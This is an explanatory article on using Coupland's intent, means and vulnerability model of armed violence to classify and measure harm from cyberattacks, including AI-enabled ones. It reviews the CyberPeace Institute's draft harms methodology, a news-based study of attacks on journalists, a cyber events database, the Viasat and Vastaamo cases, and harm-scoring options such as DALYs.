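# Classifying harms from AI-enabled cyberattacks by intent, means and vulnerability

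## What is the intent, means and vulnerability model, and where does it come from?

The intent, means and vulnerability model explains why some attacks do more harm than others in terms of three factors: what the attacker aims to bring about (intent), the attacker's available tools and skill (means), and how susceptible the people or systems under attack are to that harm (vulnerability). Robin Coupland, then a surgeon advising the International Committee of the Red Cross, set out the first version in *Armed Violence* (2001) with guns, bombs and machetes in mind. In 2023 an organisation in Geneva applied a later version to cyberattacks. How well the model fits cyberattacks matters more now that AI systems can do part of an attacker's work, because an AI system might greatly increase someone's means without changing anyone's intent.

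The model comes from public health, the study of harm and its causes across whole populations. Public health researchers ask how many people in a country fall ill or get hurt, who they are, and what would reduce the number. They study infectious disease, but also smoking, road injuries and violence, which the World Health Assembly declared a public health problem in 1996. Moore, Prothrow-Stith and colleagues observe in *Violence and Intentional Injuries* that when one person attacks and injures another, most citizens see a violent crime, and that society has relied mainly on the criminal justice system to deal with it. Public health researchers treat violence as something to prevent, and they look for risk factors, which make the harm more likely or more severe. The Small Arms Survey (2008), a research organisation in Geneva, counted the focus on prevention and the search for risk factors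 among the field's major contributions to the study of armed violence. Coupland calls a risk factor a "determinant".

### Cyberattacks, harm and AI systems

Here, "cyberattack" has the meaning given in the CyberPeace Institute's *Report of Expert Meeting on the development of a Harms Methodology* (2023): an attack through a computer network or system by someone who intends to disrupt, disable, destroy, control, manipulate or surveil computers or data, or to influence what the targets think or do. This can include an online propaganda campaign, so it is wider than the everyday meaning of an attempt to break into computers, disable them or spy on them. The Tallinn Manual, a non-binding guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, has a much narrower definition, which covers only operations that one could reasonably expect to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.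 Anyone comparing counts of cyberattacks needs to know which definition each count uses.

The target of an attack is the system or organisation that the attacker goes after. The victim is whoever suffers the harm, often someone other than the target. When attackers took patient records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, and then asked patients for money, the company was the target, but those patients were among the victims. Impact means every effect of an incident, harmful or not. Harm is a negative impact on people's health, well-being or security, or on the environment.

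A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, so the list of them keeps changing. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no human direction between steps. Some systems are both, but a frontier system may only answer questions, and a fairly weak model can run as an agent. An AI-enabled cyberattack is one in which an AI system does or assists part of the work. This is different from an attack on an AI system, such as tricking a company's chatbot into revealing customer data, which an attacker may be able to do without using AI to carry out the attack.

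### Coupland's four determinants

Health researchers commonly treat violence as a determinant of illness, as in *The association between violence exposure and general and cause-specific mortality*, a study of people who use mental health services. Coupland instead asked what determines the effects of violence. He started from a standard definition of violence as the intentional use of physical force or power, threatened or actual, that results in or is likely to result in injury, death, psychological harm, maldevelopment or deprivation. By "effects" he meant measurable outcomes, such as the number of people killed or injured in a place, or the proportion of the war-wounded who were not fighting.

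His argument begins with the history of the weapon. Before anyone can suffer a wound from a rifle, someone has to design the rifle, someone has to produce it, and someone has to put it into the hands of the person who fires it. Each stage leaves its mark on the result. From this Coupland drew four determinants:

- the potential of the weapon to cause the effect, which corresponds to its design;
- the number of potential armed users, which corresponds to production and transfer;
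- the vulnerability of the victim, meaning the potential to suffer the effect;
- the potential for violence, meaning the intentional use of physical force.

Coupland wrote that each of these four factors is "a necessary, but not a sufficient, cause" of the effects of armed violence. They interact as long as each is above zero. Weapons injure no one if nobody is willing to use force, and a willing attacker injures no one without a weapon or when all potential victims are out of reach. Coupland gave no scale for any of the four and no rule for combining them, though he allowed that some may weigh more heavily than others.

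Part of the claim is true by definition. If vulnerability is the potential to suffer the effect, anyone who has suffered it must have been vulnerable. If violence is intentional, a rifle that goes off by accident can kill someone without armed violence. Only the part about degree could turn out to be false. Coupland held that someone who identifies the determinants and understands how they interact can predict the results of designing, producing, transferring or using a weapon. Testing this claim requires data, which he and a colleague later turned to.

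His best illustration compares two ways of killing the same number of people. Aerial bombing requires someone to design and produce advanced technology, but the person who releases the bombs is far away, at the end of a chain of command. Killing that many people with machetes takes many attackers, each with "an extraordinary desire to kill." In both cases, the toll also depends on whether the potential victims can find shelter. The example suggests that the determinants can substitute for one another, since a more powerful weapon makes up for having fewer or less motivated attackers. This is probably the paper's most useful idea for anyone thinking about AI, because it implies that a change in means alone can alter who is able to do serious harm.

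Coupland also applied the model to weapons whose usual descriptions are misleading. Tear gas has killed people, although manufacturers and police forces call it "non-lethal", which is a judgement about its design. Coupland pointed to its use in confined spaces, where people are more vulnerable. He expected civilian casualties from precision air strikes to rise with the failure rate of the targeting, the area of the blast, the number of strikes, the lack of warnings and shelters, and the choice of targets in populated areas. Similarly, the CyberPeace Institute notes that a cyberattack on a power grid has more potential for harm in winter, even if the attacker and tools are the same.

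Coupland did not think of the four factors as independent, because an armed person's decision to use force is influenced by what they believe about the weapon's effect, how many other people have weapons and how exposed the victim is. He asked, without answering, whether soldiers are more likely to fire a weapon they believe is non-lethal. If something similar holds for cyberattacks, an easier tool could raise intent as well as means, and it would be a mistake to hold one fixed while estimating the effect of changing the other.

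### From four determinants to three

In 2007 Coupland was working with Nathan Taback, a Canadian statistician, on a way to turn news reports of violence into data. In *Security, insecurity and health* (2007), Coupland argued that publishing data on how insecurity affects people's health could lead to policies that make them safer. Disarmament Insight (2007), a blog about disarmament, described the model after a meeting in Geneva that September. The model still had four factors: the nature of the weapon, the number of weapons, the way the attacker used them, and the vulnerability of the victim. The intentional use of force, which had been one of the causes in 2001, was no longer on the list. Instead, an analyst would record the dead and wounded, the weapons, and details such as whether there was a wall to hide behind, and then infer intent from that record.

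The version with three determinants is the theory of violence, which the CyberPeace Institute credits to Coupland, Taback and Dobos. It assumes that violence can always be expressed in terms of its impact on the victims' health. That impact depends on the perpetrator's intent, the perpetrator's capacity to cause it, and the victim's vulnerability. Any preventive measure has to act on at least one of these.

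| | 2001 model | 2007 model | Theory of violence, as adapted for cyberattacks in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Potential for violence: the intentional use of physical force | Not a factor; the analyst infers it | Intent to cause the impact |
| Means | The weapon's potential; the number of potential armed users | The nature of the weapon; the number of weapons; the way the attacker uses them | Physical capacity, from the weapons available; for cyberattacks, computer systems and technical expertise |
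| Vulnerability | The victim's potential to suffer the effect | The victim's vulnerability, including lack of shelter | The victim's potential to suffer the impact |

Three factors are easier to remember than four, but the simplification has drawbacks. One is that "means" now covers both how powerful a weapon is and how many people have one, which can change independently. A tool can make a weapon more powerful by letting experts do more damage, or it can arm more people by letting beginners do what only experts could do before. A policy that addresses one of these changes may do little about the other.

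A second problem with the Institute's wording is that it requires the perpetrator to intend the impact, whereas the 2001 model required an intent to use force. If a pilot deliberately bombs a depot and unintentionally kills people living next door, the 2001 model can explain the deaths because the pilot intended to use force. On the Institute's wording, one of the determinants of those deaths is missing, yet they still occurred, so intent to cause the impact can't be a necessary cause. It seems better to keep the two kinds of intent apart and say which one is meant.

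In this model, vulnerability has always meant the whole potential of a system, an organisation or a person to suffer a given harm. Security engineers often use the word for a single software defect, which in this model is only a flaw. A hospital with no backups and no paper records is vulnerable even if its software is up to date.

### The Geneva meeting of November 2023

The CyberPeace Institute is a non-governmental organisation that tries to reduce the number, scale and impact of cyberattacks. In 2022 it began work on what it calls a harms methodology, a standard way of measuring what cyberattacks do to people, society and the environment. Existing measures mostly concerned the target, such as how long its systems were down, how much the repair cost and how many records the intruders took. On 7 November 2023 the institute presented a draft to 35 participants, in Geneva and online, from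 international organisations, non-governmental organisations and the legal, technical and academic communities. It asked them to assess the theory of violence, among other things.

After the meeting, the Institute defined cyber violence as any use of digital and information technologies that harms people's health, their physical or economic security, or the environment. The harm may be direct or indirect, temporary or permanent, immediate or delayed. The use may be purposeful or negligent, and the definition can also cover threats of use and autonomous action by the technology itself.

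This definition does not fully fit the theory behind it. The Institute wrote that the theory implies an intention of harm, and that cyber violence by its nature has an intent to harm. But under the definition, a negligent administrator can commit cyber violence, and so, apparently, can a program acting on its own, without anyone intending harm. The Institute had loosened the wording because experts at the meeting objected to making intent a condition of harm. That was a sensible choice for an organisation that wants to count harm however it comes about, but the Institute did not revise the theory, which still treats intent as a necessary cause.

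All of this comes from a draft methodology that the CyberPeace Institute published in December 2023. The Institute warned that the contents might change and asked readers not to use or cite them without permission before the methodology was final, which it expected in 2024. In a later statement to a United Nations working group, it said it was continuing to "develop and finalise" the methodology. It had hoped to hold a second expert meeting between April and June 2024. *Second Expert Meeting on the development of a Harms Methodology* (2024), a notice listed under September of that year, describes the meeting as still in preparation. No final methodology seems to have followed, although one may exist, so it is safest to treat the definitions as provisional.

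### Did two workshops agree on the model?

*Cyber-sensorium* (Coupland and Taback, 2024) says in its abstract that experts at two workshops agreed on a framework, similar to those of public health, that looks at the perpetrators' intent, the means available to them and the vulnerability of the targets. The workshops were the Geneva meeting and one in New York on 9 January 2024, hosted by Google and CyberGreen, an organisation that promotes the measurement of internet health. The body of the paper, however, attributes agreement on the determinants to the Geneva meeting alone. It says only that the New York participants shared the broader aim of thinking about cyberattacks in terms of health.

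The claim that the experts in Geneva agreed is roughly right, but "agreed" is a strong word because it leaves out their dissent. The CyberPeace Institute recorded that the experts' feedback confirmed that the theory applies to cyber violence, but that some thought the differences between cyber and physical attacks might make it "untenable", since not every cyberattack has a violent impact. The participants did not see the theory as necessary for defining harm, though some argued that vulnerability is an important part of assessing harm. Others worried that a government might use a broader notion of violence to justify retaliating against a cyberattack. Supporters valued the theory mostly for practical reasons, since it could help explain how an attack came about and offered three places to intervene to stop a repeat. The Institute kept the theory and stated that the report's positions were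 its own and not those of the experts.

The claim looks wrong for New York. Neither CyberGreen's *Inaugural Workshop on Cyber Public Health* (2024), which is the full record of the day, nor its *Summary Report* presents the three determinants as a framework or records that the roughly 35 participants endorsed one. Both documents also carry a warning that they record points people raised and do not represent a consensus, so even a clear statement of the model in them would not have shown that the participants agreed on it. Taback gave one of the two keynote talks. By CyberGreen's account, he spoke about how public health differs from medicine, about defining and collecting data, and about the danger of measuring a convenient substitute for the outcome that matters, such as tumour size instead of patient survival.

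The workshop's programme, called cyber public health, aims to measure and improve the security of whole populations of computers, accounts and users. Participants spent much of their time discussing what to count, a question that comes before any discussion of determinants. A person may have many accounts, for example, and a thief who takes over one may or may not disrupt that person's life. Participants also discussed vulnerability, including how delaying software updates leaves people more exposed. But CyberGreen complained that existing models focus "too narrowly on the adversary-defender dyad", and the same complaint could easily apply to the theory of violence, with its perpetrator and victim.

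The two approaches are still compatible. Coupland's 2001 list included the number of potential armed users, which is a fact about a population, and a researcher could similarly count the exposed systems in a country. Nobody at the New York workshop seems to have made that connection on the record.

### The cyber-sensorium

Coupland and Taback's main proposal is to apply the model to a new object, the "cyber-sensorium", which is all computers, computer services, connections, data banks and internet-connected devices considered together. They suggest that it has much in common with an animal's brain, spinal cord and nerves. Like a nervous system, it can go wrong in several ways. Someone can damage its structure by cutting a cable or wrecking a data bank, much as an injury damages the brain. Its function can fail while its structure is intact, as in a breach of confidential data, which they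 compare to depression or schizophrenia. Harm can also occur while structure and function are both normal. Their examples are phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or access), misinformation and the insertion of malware, and they compare this state to a healthy mind under stress or in grief.

They would then widen the definition of cyber violence so that dysfunction in any part of the cyber-sensorium counts as harm. This departs from the Institute's earlier decision to count damage to institutions only where it leads to harm to people or the environment. At the New York workshop, one question CyberGreen noted for further work was whether an infected machine matters if the infection has no negative effect. Under the wider definition it could matter, provided the infection causes some dysfunction, even if no person is worse off.

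Coupland and Taback argue that the cyber-sensorium is now integral to human well-being, so an attack on it is an attack on humanity. This is a reason to protect it, but less clearly a reason to count every malfunction as a harm in its own right, because the argument rests on what the system does for people. They ask whether the idea is valid, and claim only that the theory of violence applies if it is. The rest of the model does not depend on accepting the comparison with a nervous system. Its determinants are still a perpetrator's purposeful use of technical capacity and the vulnerability of the part under attack.

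### Where "threat" fits

Because Coupland and Taback describe their framework as a way to analyse cyber threats, a reader might take "threat" for a fourth item alongside intent, means and vulnerability. It is the thing under analysis. A threat is a possible attack together with whoever might carry it out, and security analysts often judge how serious one is by looking at intent and capability together. An analyst who scored threat as a separate factor would therefore be counting intent and means twice. (The word has another sense in the definitions of violence, where threatening to use force is itself a violent act.)

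The confusion is understandable, because some related models include the dangerous event as a factor. *Association between conflict intensity and health outcomes in contemporary conflicts* treats the risk of a poor health outcome as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, where the hazard is the armed conflict itself. That suits researchers who are studying a war's effects on a country's health and can take the war as given. Coupland's model breaks the event down into its determinants. Suppose a criminal group might encrypt a hospital's files and demand a ransom. The group and its possible attack are the threat. The determinants are what the group wants, what it can do, and how easily the hospital and its patients could be harmed.

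## Has the model been tested on data?

The model has been partly tested. Taback and Coupland twice turned news reports of armed violence into data, and both times the determinants were related to how often victims died. Their results are about how severe attacks were, not how likely they were to happen. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on cyberattacks, and a large public database of cyber incidents lacks most of the information needed for one.

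### Two studies of news reports

Taback and Coupland began with a pilot study, *Towards Collation and Modelling of the Global Cost of Armed Violence on Civilians* (2005). They coded 100 randomly selected news reports and found that each determinant independently influenced mortality, which normally means that a link remains after allowing for the other factors. The model predicts this result, but 100 reports is a small sample for separating several factors that often occur together.

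Their larger study, of attacks on journalists, came out in 2006 as a chapter in a book from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), *Thinking Outside the Box in Multilateral Disarmament and Arms Control Negotiations*. They chose journalists because journalists are a distinct and usually unarmed group, and because the press tends to report attacks on its own members. They searched a news archive for English-language reports from 1999 to 2003 with "journalist" and a word such as "killed", "injured" or "arrested" in the headline. They left out Western Europe, North America, Australia, Japan and New Zealand. They found 511 reports and treated each as one event.

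For each event they recorded whether the attackers killed, wounded, kidnapped, detained or threatened a journalist. They then coded the four determinants from Coupland's 2001 list:

- the weapon, as a firearm, an explosive or something else;
- the potential number of weapons, by whether the attackers were civilians, police, an organised armed group or soldiers;
- vulnerability, by whether something had increased it (for example, the attackers had tied the journalist up first);
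- intent, by whether the attackers meant to cause all, some or none of the effects that the journalist suffered.

The type of attacker is a poor substitute for the number of weapons, because a soldier may act alone and everyone in a crowd of civilians may have a gun. It also reflects things other than weapons. For example, police were the most common attackers when a journalist was detained, presumably because detaining people is part of their job. The code for intent has a different problem. Taback and Coupland labelled it "intentional use of force", but they recorded whether the attackers intended the effects. These are different kinds of intent, and they need to be kept separate in the model.

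### What they found about each determinant

A journalist died in 149 of the 511 events (29%) and was wounded in 131 (26%). A detention occurred in 147 events, a threat in 76 and a kidnapping in 32. Some events had more than one of these effects.

Attackers had deliberately increased the journalist's vulnerability in 27 events. According to the UNIDIR chapter, the risk of death was 3.54 times higher in these events than in the others, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 1.52 to 8.40. The risk was fairly clearly higher, but how much higher is uncertain. The 3.54 is also an odds ratio, which Taback and Coupland used to approximate relative risk, and the approximation is poor when the outcome is common. If about 29% of the other events were lethal, an odds ratio of 3.54 implies that about 59% of these 27 were, which is about twice the risk.

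It is also hard to say how much of this was due to vulnerability, because vulnerability and intent go together in these cases. Someone who ties up a journalist before shooting probably wants the journalist dead. The chapter's statistical methods compare one factor at a time, so they can't separate the two. The only claim of independent effects comes from the much smaller pilot.

In some events, the attackers intended none of the harm, and the journalist was harmed only because they happened to be there. The risk of being wounded in those events was 11.52 times higher than that of being killed, according to UNIDIR, with an interval from 2.96 to 64.97. The wide interval suggests there were few such events, but the finding still supports the idea that intent affects severity. These events are also examples of harm that no attacker intended, which the theory as the CyberPeace Institute words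 it can't explain.

Some of the link between intent and death could come from the coding, because the person coding each event inferred intent from a news report, typically about 200 words long, that also gave the outcome. A coder who reads that a journalist died from a single shot may well conclude that the killing was deliberate, whatever the gunman intended.

The results on means are mixed. The type of weapon was strongly related to whether the journalist died, and so was the type of attacker. A journalist died in 46% of the events where organised armed groups were the attackers, 36% of those with civilian attackers and 31% of those with soldiers. Civilians were the attackers in 66 of the 149 lethal events and armed groups in 37, because civilians were behind far more events in total. Taback and Coupland concluded that attacks by small groups were more lethal, but they had no direct measure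 of group size.

They also looked for changes over time. In the Middle East and North Africa, a journalist died in 2 of 18 events before 30 September 2001 and in 9 of 24 afterwards, and soldiers caused seven of the later deaths. They called such a summary a "security profile" and suggested that it might help to predict the effects of violence when the risk factors are known. They did not try to predict the outcomes of events they had not already coded, so they did not test Coupland's stronger claim that someone who understands the determinants can predict results.

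### Working out one odds ratio

The comparison of firearms with explosives is simple enough to do by hand. These are the events in which the attackers used only one of the two, according to the UNIDIR chapter:

| | A journalist died | No journalist died | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms only | 101 | 51 | 152 |
| Explosives only | 8 | 17 | 25 |

The odds of a death are the number of events with a death divided by the number without one. For firearms that is 101/51, or about 1.98. For explosives it is 8/17, or about 0.47. The odds ratio is one divided by the other:

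(101/51) / (8/17) ≈ 4.2

A journalist died in 66% of the firearm events and 32% of the explosive events, so the risk was about twice as high in firearm events and the odds were about four times as high. The odds ratio is a rough estimate because there were only 25 explosive events. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 10.4.

Newspapers may not report every attack in which nobody dies, but this doesn't change the odds ratio if they miss the same share for every weapon. If they miss half, for example, the true counts of non-lethal events are 102 and 34 instead of 51 and 17, and the odds ratio is still 4.2. If they miss half of the non-lethal shootings but report every explosion, the true ratio is only about 2.1, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

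The ratio measures lethality per event, meaning how often an attack that made the news killed a journalist, so even a perfectly accurate ratio would not show that guns do more harm than bombs. An explosion that wounds thirty people and kills none counts as one non-lethal event, the same as a shooting that wounds one person. The journalists study also left out everyone who was not a journalist. According to Taback and Coupland, explosives had low lethality because an attacker can aim a gun, but not a bomb, at one person's vital organs.

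*Health Care in Danger* (Coupland and Wille, 2011), a later study that Coupland led for the International Committee of the Red Cross, applied the same general method to 655 violent incidents affecting health care in 16 countries. These incidents killed or injured 1,834 people, and those involving explosive weapons had a much greater impact on both people and health-care facilities. This doesn't contradict the result for journalists, because a weapon can be less likely to kill each person it hits and still hurt far more people in total. Anyone who compares cyberattacks will also have to choose a unit, because an attack that badly disrupts one hospital and an attack that slightly disrupts a thousand clinics will rank differently depending on whether the analyst counts events or people.

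### Why the data can't show how likely an attack is

Taback and Coupland said their main limitation was that press reports were incomplete and possibly inaccurate. Information about the weapon was missing from 244 of the 511 reports, mostly those about threats, detentions and kidnappings. They had hoped journalists would describe attacks on colleagues in more detail than other attacks, but found no obvious sign of this. They also thought the press underreported threats. Disarmament Insight noted that many participants at the 2007 meeting in Geneva had doubts about the quality of media reports as data.

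The problem persists in the work of Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), a British charity that counts casualties from explosive weapons with a method adapted from Coupland and Taback's. AOAV's *Methodology* explains that the charity relies on reports from shortly after an attack and cannot check whether a wounded person later died. A late death therefore stays in the data as an injury, which affects any estimate of lethality. News reports also concentrate on the immediate casualties. Of 2,500 incidents that AOAV recorded in 2021, only 266 came with a report of damage to the location.

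A bigger problem for risk assessment is that no one knew how many journalists were working in each place. If ten journalists die in a country where 1,000 are working, and five die in a country where 50 are, news reports make the first country look twice as dangerous, although the risk to each journalist is ten times higher in the second. Taback and Coupland accepted that they therefore could not calculate absolute risk. They suspected that the data included few events from sub-Saharan Africa because few journalists worked there, rather than because it was safe.

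The data also include only events that happened, and mostly those that had an effect. A shot that missed a journalist would probably not be included, because the search looked for words like "killed" and "injured" in the headline. AOAV similarly includes only events with at least one casualty. Without data on missed and prevented attacks, researchers can compare how severe attacks were, but they can't test Coupland's claim that removing any one determinant prevents the harm.

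This limits how the method can be used. Disarmament Insight thought it could support a "probabilistic risk assessment" of a country or region. The method could help estimate severity, but estimates of likelihood would have to come from elsewhere. Coupland and Wille were more cautious and stated that their study did not aim to assess risk or establish trends.

### What a cyber equivalent would need

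The University of Maryland already does something similar for cyberattacks. Its Cyber Events Database covers incidents from 2014 onwards, drawn from public sources, mainly news reports. It held 16,382 events in 175 countries as of February 2026 (Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn, *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0*, 2026), and 16,729 events after the university extended the data through March (University of Maryland, *GoTech Launches Cyber Events Database 2.0 Web Platform*, 2026). Software collects articles that might describe an incident, and a researcher decides whether each incident belongs in the database and codes it in up to 45 fields.

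That is over thirty times as many events as Taback and Coupland had. But the extra events don't help much if the determinants are missing from the data, and only one of the three determinants has its own field.

| | Journalists study | Cyber Events Database |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the attackers intended all, some or none of the effects | Motive, such as money, espionage, sabotage or protest |
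| Means | Type of weapon; type of attacker, standing in for the number of weapons | Name and type of attacker; nothing on tools or skill |
| Vulnerability | Whether something had increased it | No field; only the target's industry and location |
| Outcome | Death, wounds, kidnapping, detention or threat | Disruption or theft of data, with some measures of severity; no field for harm to people |

Motive is useful but isn't quite the same as intent. A gang that locks a hospital's files wants money, and a researcher would record a financial motive whether the gang hoped to avoid hurting patients, didn't care or was counting on hurting them. The motive categories are also partly defined by what the attacker did. Harry, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Events Database Codebook*, define the financial motive as taking sensitive data for direct or indirect gain, and sabotage as intentional,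 irreparable destruction. A test using these data would find that saboteurs destroy more than thieves, partly because sabotage is defined as destruction.

The database has even less detail on means than the journalists study, which distinguished guns from bombs. Harry and colleagues classify each event by the part of the target's computer systems that was most affected, "regardless of the tactics or techniques" behind it. An attack that needed a team of experts can therefore get the same code as one that a beginner carried out with a downloaded tool. The database doesn't record vulnerability either. It can show that a hospital was the target, but has no field for whether the hospital had backups, up-to-date software or a way to work on paper.

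The database also doesn't record whether attackers used AI. Harry and colleagues say they will explore ways of identifying AI-enabled events, but the University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database* page still had no field for AI use when the data ran to July 2026. A researcher could search the short written descriptions for mentions of AI, but an event without a mention might still have involved it, because victims often don't learn how the attacker wrote the malware or chose the target. A comparison based on such a search would probably count many AI-enabled attacks as "non-AI".

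The database also has the same selection problem as the journalists study, in this case by design. Harry and colleagues include only events that had a discernible effect on an identifiable victim, which excludes failed intrusions and flaws that nobody exploited. If AI systems led to ten times as many attempts and defenders stopped all the extra ones, the database would show no change.

A rise in the count wouldn't prove much either, because it depends on where people look. In January 2025 the team added a service that monitors news in more than 65 languages. The United States' share of recorded events was 48.8% before the change and 36.9% after, which Harry and colleagues think probably reflects better coverage of other countries rather than a change in the attacks. They also describe a World Bank study that combined their data with AI tools and found over 30,000 public incidents from 2014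 to 2023. The University of Maryland had recorded 13,327 for the same years. The two may not have counted the same things, but the gap is large enough to be a reason for caution about treating either number as the real total.

A proper test of severity may be feasible on a smaller scale. Researchers could collect a few hundred ransomware attacks on hospitals and record whether each hospital had usable offline backups before the attack. They could then count the attacks that delayed patients' care and calculate an odds ratio in the same way as for guns and bombs. They would also need to record the attackers' tools and skill, and which steps of the attack an AI system carried out, with "unknown" kept separate from "none". Ideally, the people coding intent would not have seen the outcome. Compulsory reports would be better than news articles for some of this data. The US health department, for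 example, already collects reports of health-data breaches that affect 500 or more people, although these reports might not cover delayed care.

Estimating likelihood would be harder because it would require records of both failed and successful attacks, and a count of the systems and people exposed to attack. Cybersecurity mostly lacks this data.

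## What counts as harm from a cyberattack, and how can it be measured?

Taback and Coupland's studies used an outcome that was easy to recognise, whether a journalist had died. Few cyberattacks kill anyone in a way that a news report could show. Most of the harm reaches people indirectly, through a cancelled operation, an empty bank account or a stranger reading their medical notes. The theory of violence starts from impact and works back to intent, means and vulnerability, so anyone applying it to cyberattacks must first decide which impacts count as harm and how to compare them.

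### Five kinds of harm

The CyberPeace Institute sorts harm into five categories:

- Physical harm is injury or death, or damage to physical or digital objects.
- Psychological harm is severe mental suffering "tantamount to injury".
- Social harm is damage to people's autonomy, their development, or their access to cultural, intellectual and informational resources.
- Deprivational harm is material or economic damage, or the loss of things such as essential services, income, work or education. It includes damage to reputation.
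- Environmental harm is widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

Some of these definitions don't fit the Institute's general definition of harm, which covers only negative effects on people and the environment. For example, a wiped hard drive counts as physical harm even if nobody wanted the data on it. This is consistent with Coupland and Taback's cyber-sensorium proposal, which counts dysfunction itself as harm. The threshold for psychological harm, taken from the Tallinn Manual, is high enough that months of ordinary worry about leaked records might not meet it. Experts at the Geneva meeting doubted that a cyberattack was likely to cause environmental harm, and the Institute has not yet suggested any indicators for it.

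Other researchers count different things as harm. In *A taxonomy of cyber-harms* (2018), Agrafiotis, Nurse and colleagues listed the harms that organisations suffer by considering what could happen to their assets. The CyberPeace Institute summarises work by Florian Egloff and James Shires on states' use of cyber weapons. Egloff and Shires focused on violence, which they limited to intentional harm to things that people value.

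| | CyberPeace Institute | Agrafiotis and colleagues | Egloff and Shires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what suffers the harm | People and the environment | Organisations | People |
| Categories | Physical, psychological, social, deprivational, environmental | Physical or digital, economic, psychological, reputational, social and societal | The body, emotional life, community |
| Damage to property | Physical or deprivational harm | Physical or digital harm, or economic harm | Counts only if it affects one of the three areas |
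| Must the attacker intend harm? | No | No, but the harm must come from an attack | Yes |

The last row matters most for the model. If only intended harm counts, nobody can use the data to test whether intent makes attacks more harmful, because the definition excludes unintended harm. The Institute's approach avoids this problem because an analyst can record the harm first and look into intent afterwards.

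Categories can also overlap. One example from the Geneva meeting was a punch in public, which can cause both physical and psychological harm. But recording it as physical, bodily and kinetic harm would count the same harm three times. Similarly, if a company loses customers after a data breach, an analyst could easily count the lost sales twice, as economic harm and as reputational harm.

### Direct and indirect results

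The CyberPeace Institute distinguishes direct from indirect results of a cyberattack mainly by how certain the cause is. A direct result would have been impossible without the incident, while an indirect result may have been impossible or may only have been less severe. But the Institute also counts the knock-on effects of direct results as indirect, and the two tests can conflict. The blackmail of Vastaamo's patients would have been impossible without the theft of their records, so it is direct by the first test, but it is indirect by the second because it was a knock-on effect of the theft.

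Experts at the meeting asked where to stop counting indirect harm, and said that different assessors need to stop at the same place. One suggestion was to describe indirect harm rather than total it, much as the Mercalli scale rates an earthquake by what people felt and the damage it did, whereas the Richter scale measures the size of the earthquake itself. The Institute accepts that nobody can quantify all the indirect harm from an incident.

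Some of the harm from a cyberattack may come from how the victim responds to it. Security Magazine's *Ransomware, Data Breaches Leading to Increase in Fatal Heart Attacks at Hospitals?* describes research that found death rates among heart attack patients rose in the months and years after a hospital suffered a data breach. The researchers attributed the rise to changes hospitals made to their security afterwards, rather than to the hackers. An analyst who stopped counting once the computers worked again would miss these deaths.

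### What the number of machines leaves out

The CyberPeace Institute presented two cases in Geneva. One took place on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, when attackers used data-erasing malware to disable modems on a satellite internet network owned by Viasat, an American company. According to the Institute, 40,000 to 45,000 modems went offline and thousands never worked again. Some customers had no internet for more than two weeks. A German energy company lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines at 1,217 wind farms, and recovery took about nine weeks.

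The number of modems measures the damage to equipment reasonably well, but it counts a modem in a French holiday home the same as one in a Ukrainian town under attack. The main human impact the Institute lists is that tens of thousands of Ukrainian civilians couldn't get reliable information from their government during the fighting. The Institute gives no figure for how many of them were harmed as a result. The turbine figure doesn't measure harm to people either, because the company lost remote control of the turbines, which isn't the same as losing the electricity.

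Kulyk, Kickbusch and Mayer (2025), in *It's like an explosion*, looked at what cyber operations have done to Ukrainian civilians since the invasion. They found harms that a count of broken devices would not show, including a lack of information, loss of essential services, physical harm, anxiety and distrust of the government.

The second case is Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. Intruders got into its systems in November 2018 and March 2019, but the company didn't hear from them until September 2020, when they demanded 40 bitcoin (about €450,000). After Vastaamo refused to pay, the intruders published 100 patient records a day and asked patients for €500 each to take theirs offline. The CyberPeace Institute says they stole about 36,000 patient records, including children's. Around 30,000 people probably received a demand, and more than 25,000 went to the police. Distressed callers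 overwhelmed mental health and victim support charities. Vastaamo, which had 28 therapy centres, went bankrupt and closed in March 2021.

The Viasat attack probably affected thousands of times more machines than the Vastaamo attack, since the therapy records may have been on a single server. Far more records were stolen from Vastaamo, because the attack on Viasat seems to have been meant to interrupt the service, not steal data. Neither count measures which attack hurt people more. The 25,000 police reports are a better guide to the harm from the Vastaamo attack, because each came from someone who thought the matter serious enough to report, although the number also depends on how easy reporting is.

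Both counts also leave out whether the harm is reversible, which experts in Geneva suggested using to grade it. Viasat's customers could get new modems, but a patient can't regain privacy once a stranger has read what they told a therapist.

### One score, several ratings or natural units?

An analyst who wants to compare the two attacks could score their harms. The CyberPeace Institute reviewed several methods of assessing harm and found that only two explicitly scored it. One, from the consulting firm Deloitte, used natural units such as money. The other, the Institute's own earlier method, gave each harm a weight and added them into one abstract score.

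A single score for the harm from a cyberattack is easy to explain and to campaign with. Computer Weekly describes a British centre that rates major cyberattacks on a scale like the one for hurricanes, using financial models and data on disruptions such as cancelled flights and hospital procedures. But experts in Geneva objected that an abstract score has little basis in reality, since it means something only relative to the scores of other attacks. They also preferred to mark missing data as unknown rather than give it a middle weight, which would make an uninvestigated attack look moderately harmful.

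Natural units such as deaths and dollars need no explanation, but there is no obvious unit for the loss of privacy. The Institute's third option was a scorecard with separate ratings for physical, psychological, social and deprivational harm. This seems the best default, because it shows which kinds of harm occurred and doesn't require anyone to say how much anxiety equals one death. But it often can't show which of two attacks was worse. A government using only a scorecard to choose between funding hospital backups and counselling for victims of data leaks would still have to weigh one kind of harm against another by instinct.

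Experts also mentioned the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which health researchers use to compare diseases that kill with diseases that don't. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. The total for a disease or an attack has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (people affected × disability weight × years affected)

The disability weight runs from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as death. Take two invented attacks. The first leads to the death of one hospital patient who would otherwise have lived for another 15 years, which is 15 DALYs. The second leaks therapy records and gives 25,000 people mild anxiety for six months. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the toll of diseases worldwide, has used a weight of 0.03 for mild anxiety disorders:

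25,000 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 375 DALYs

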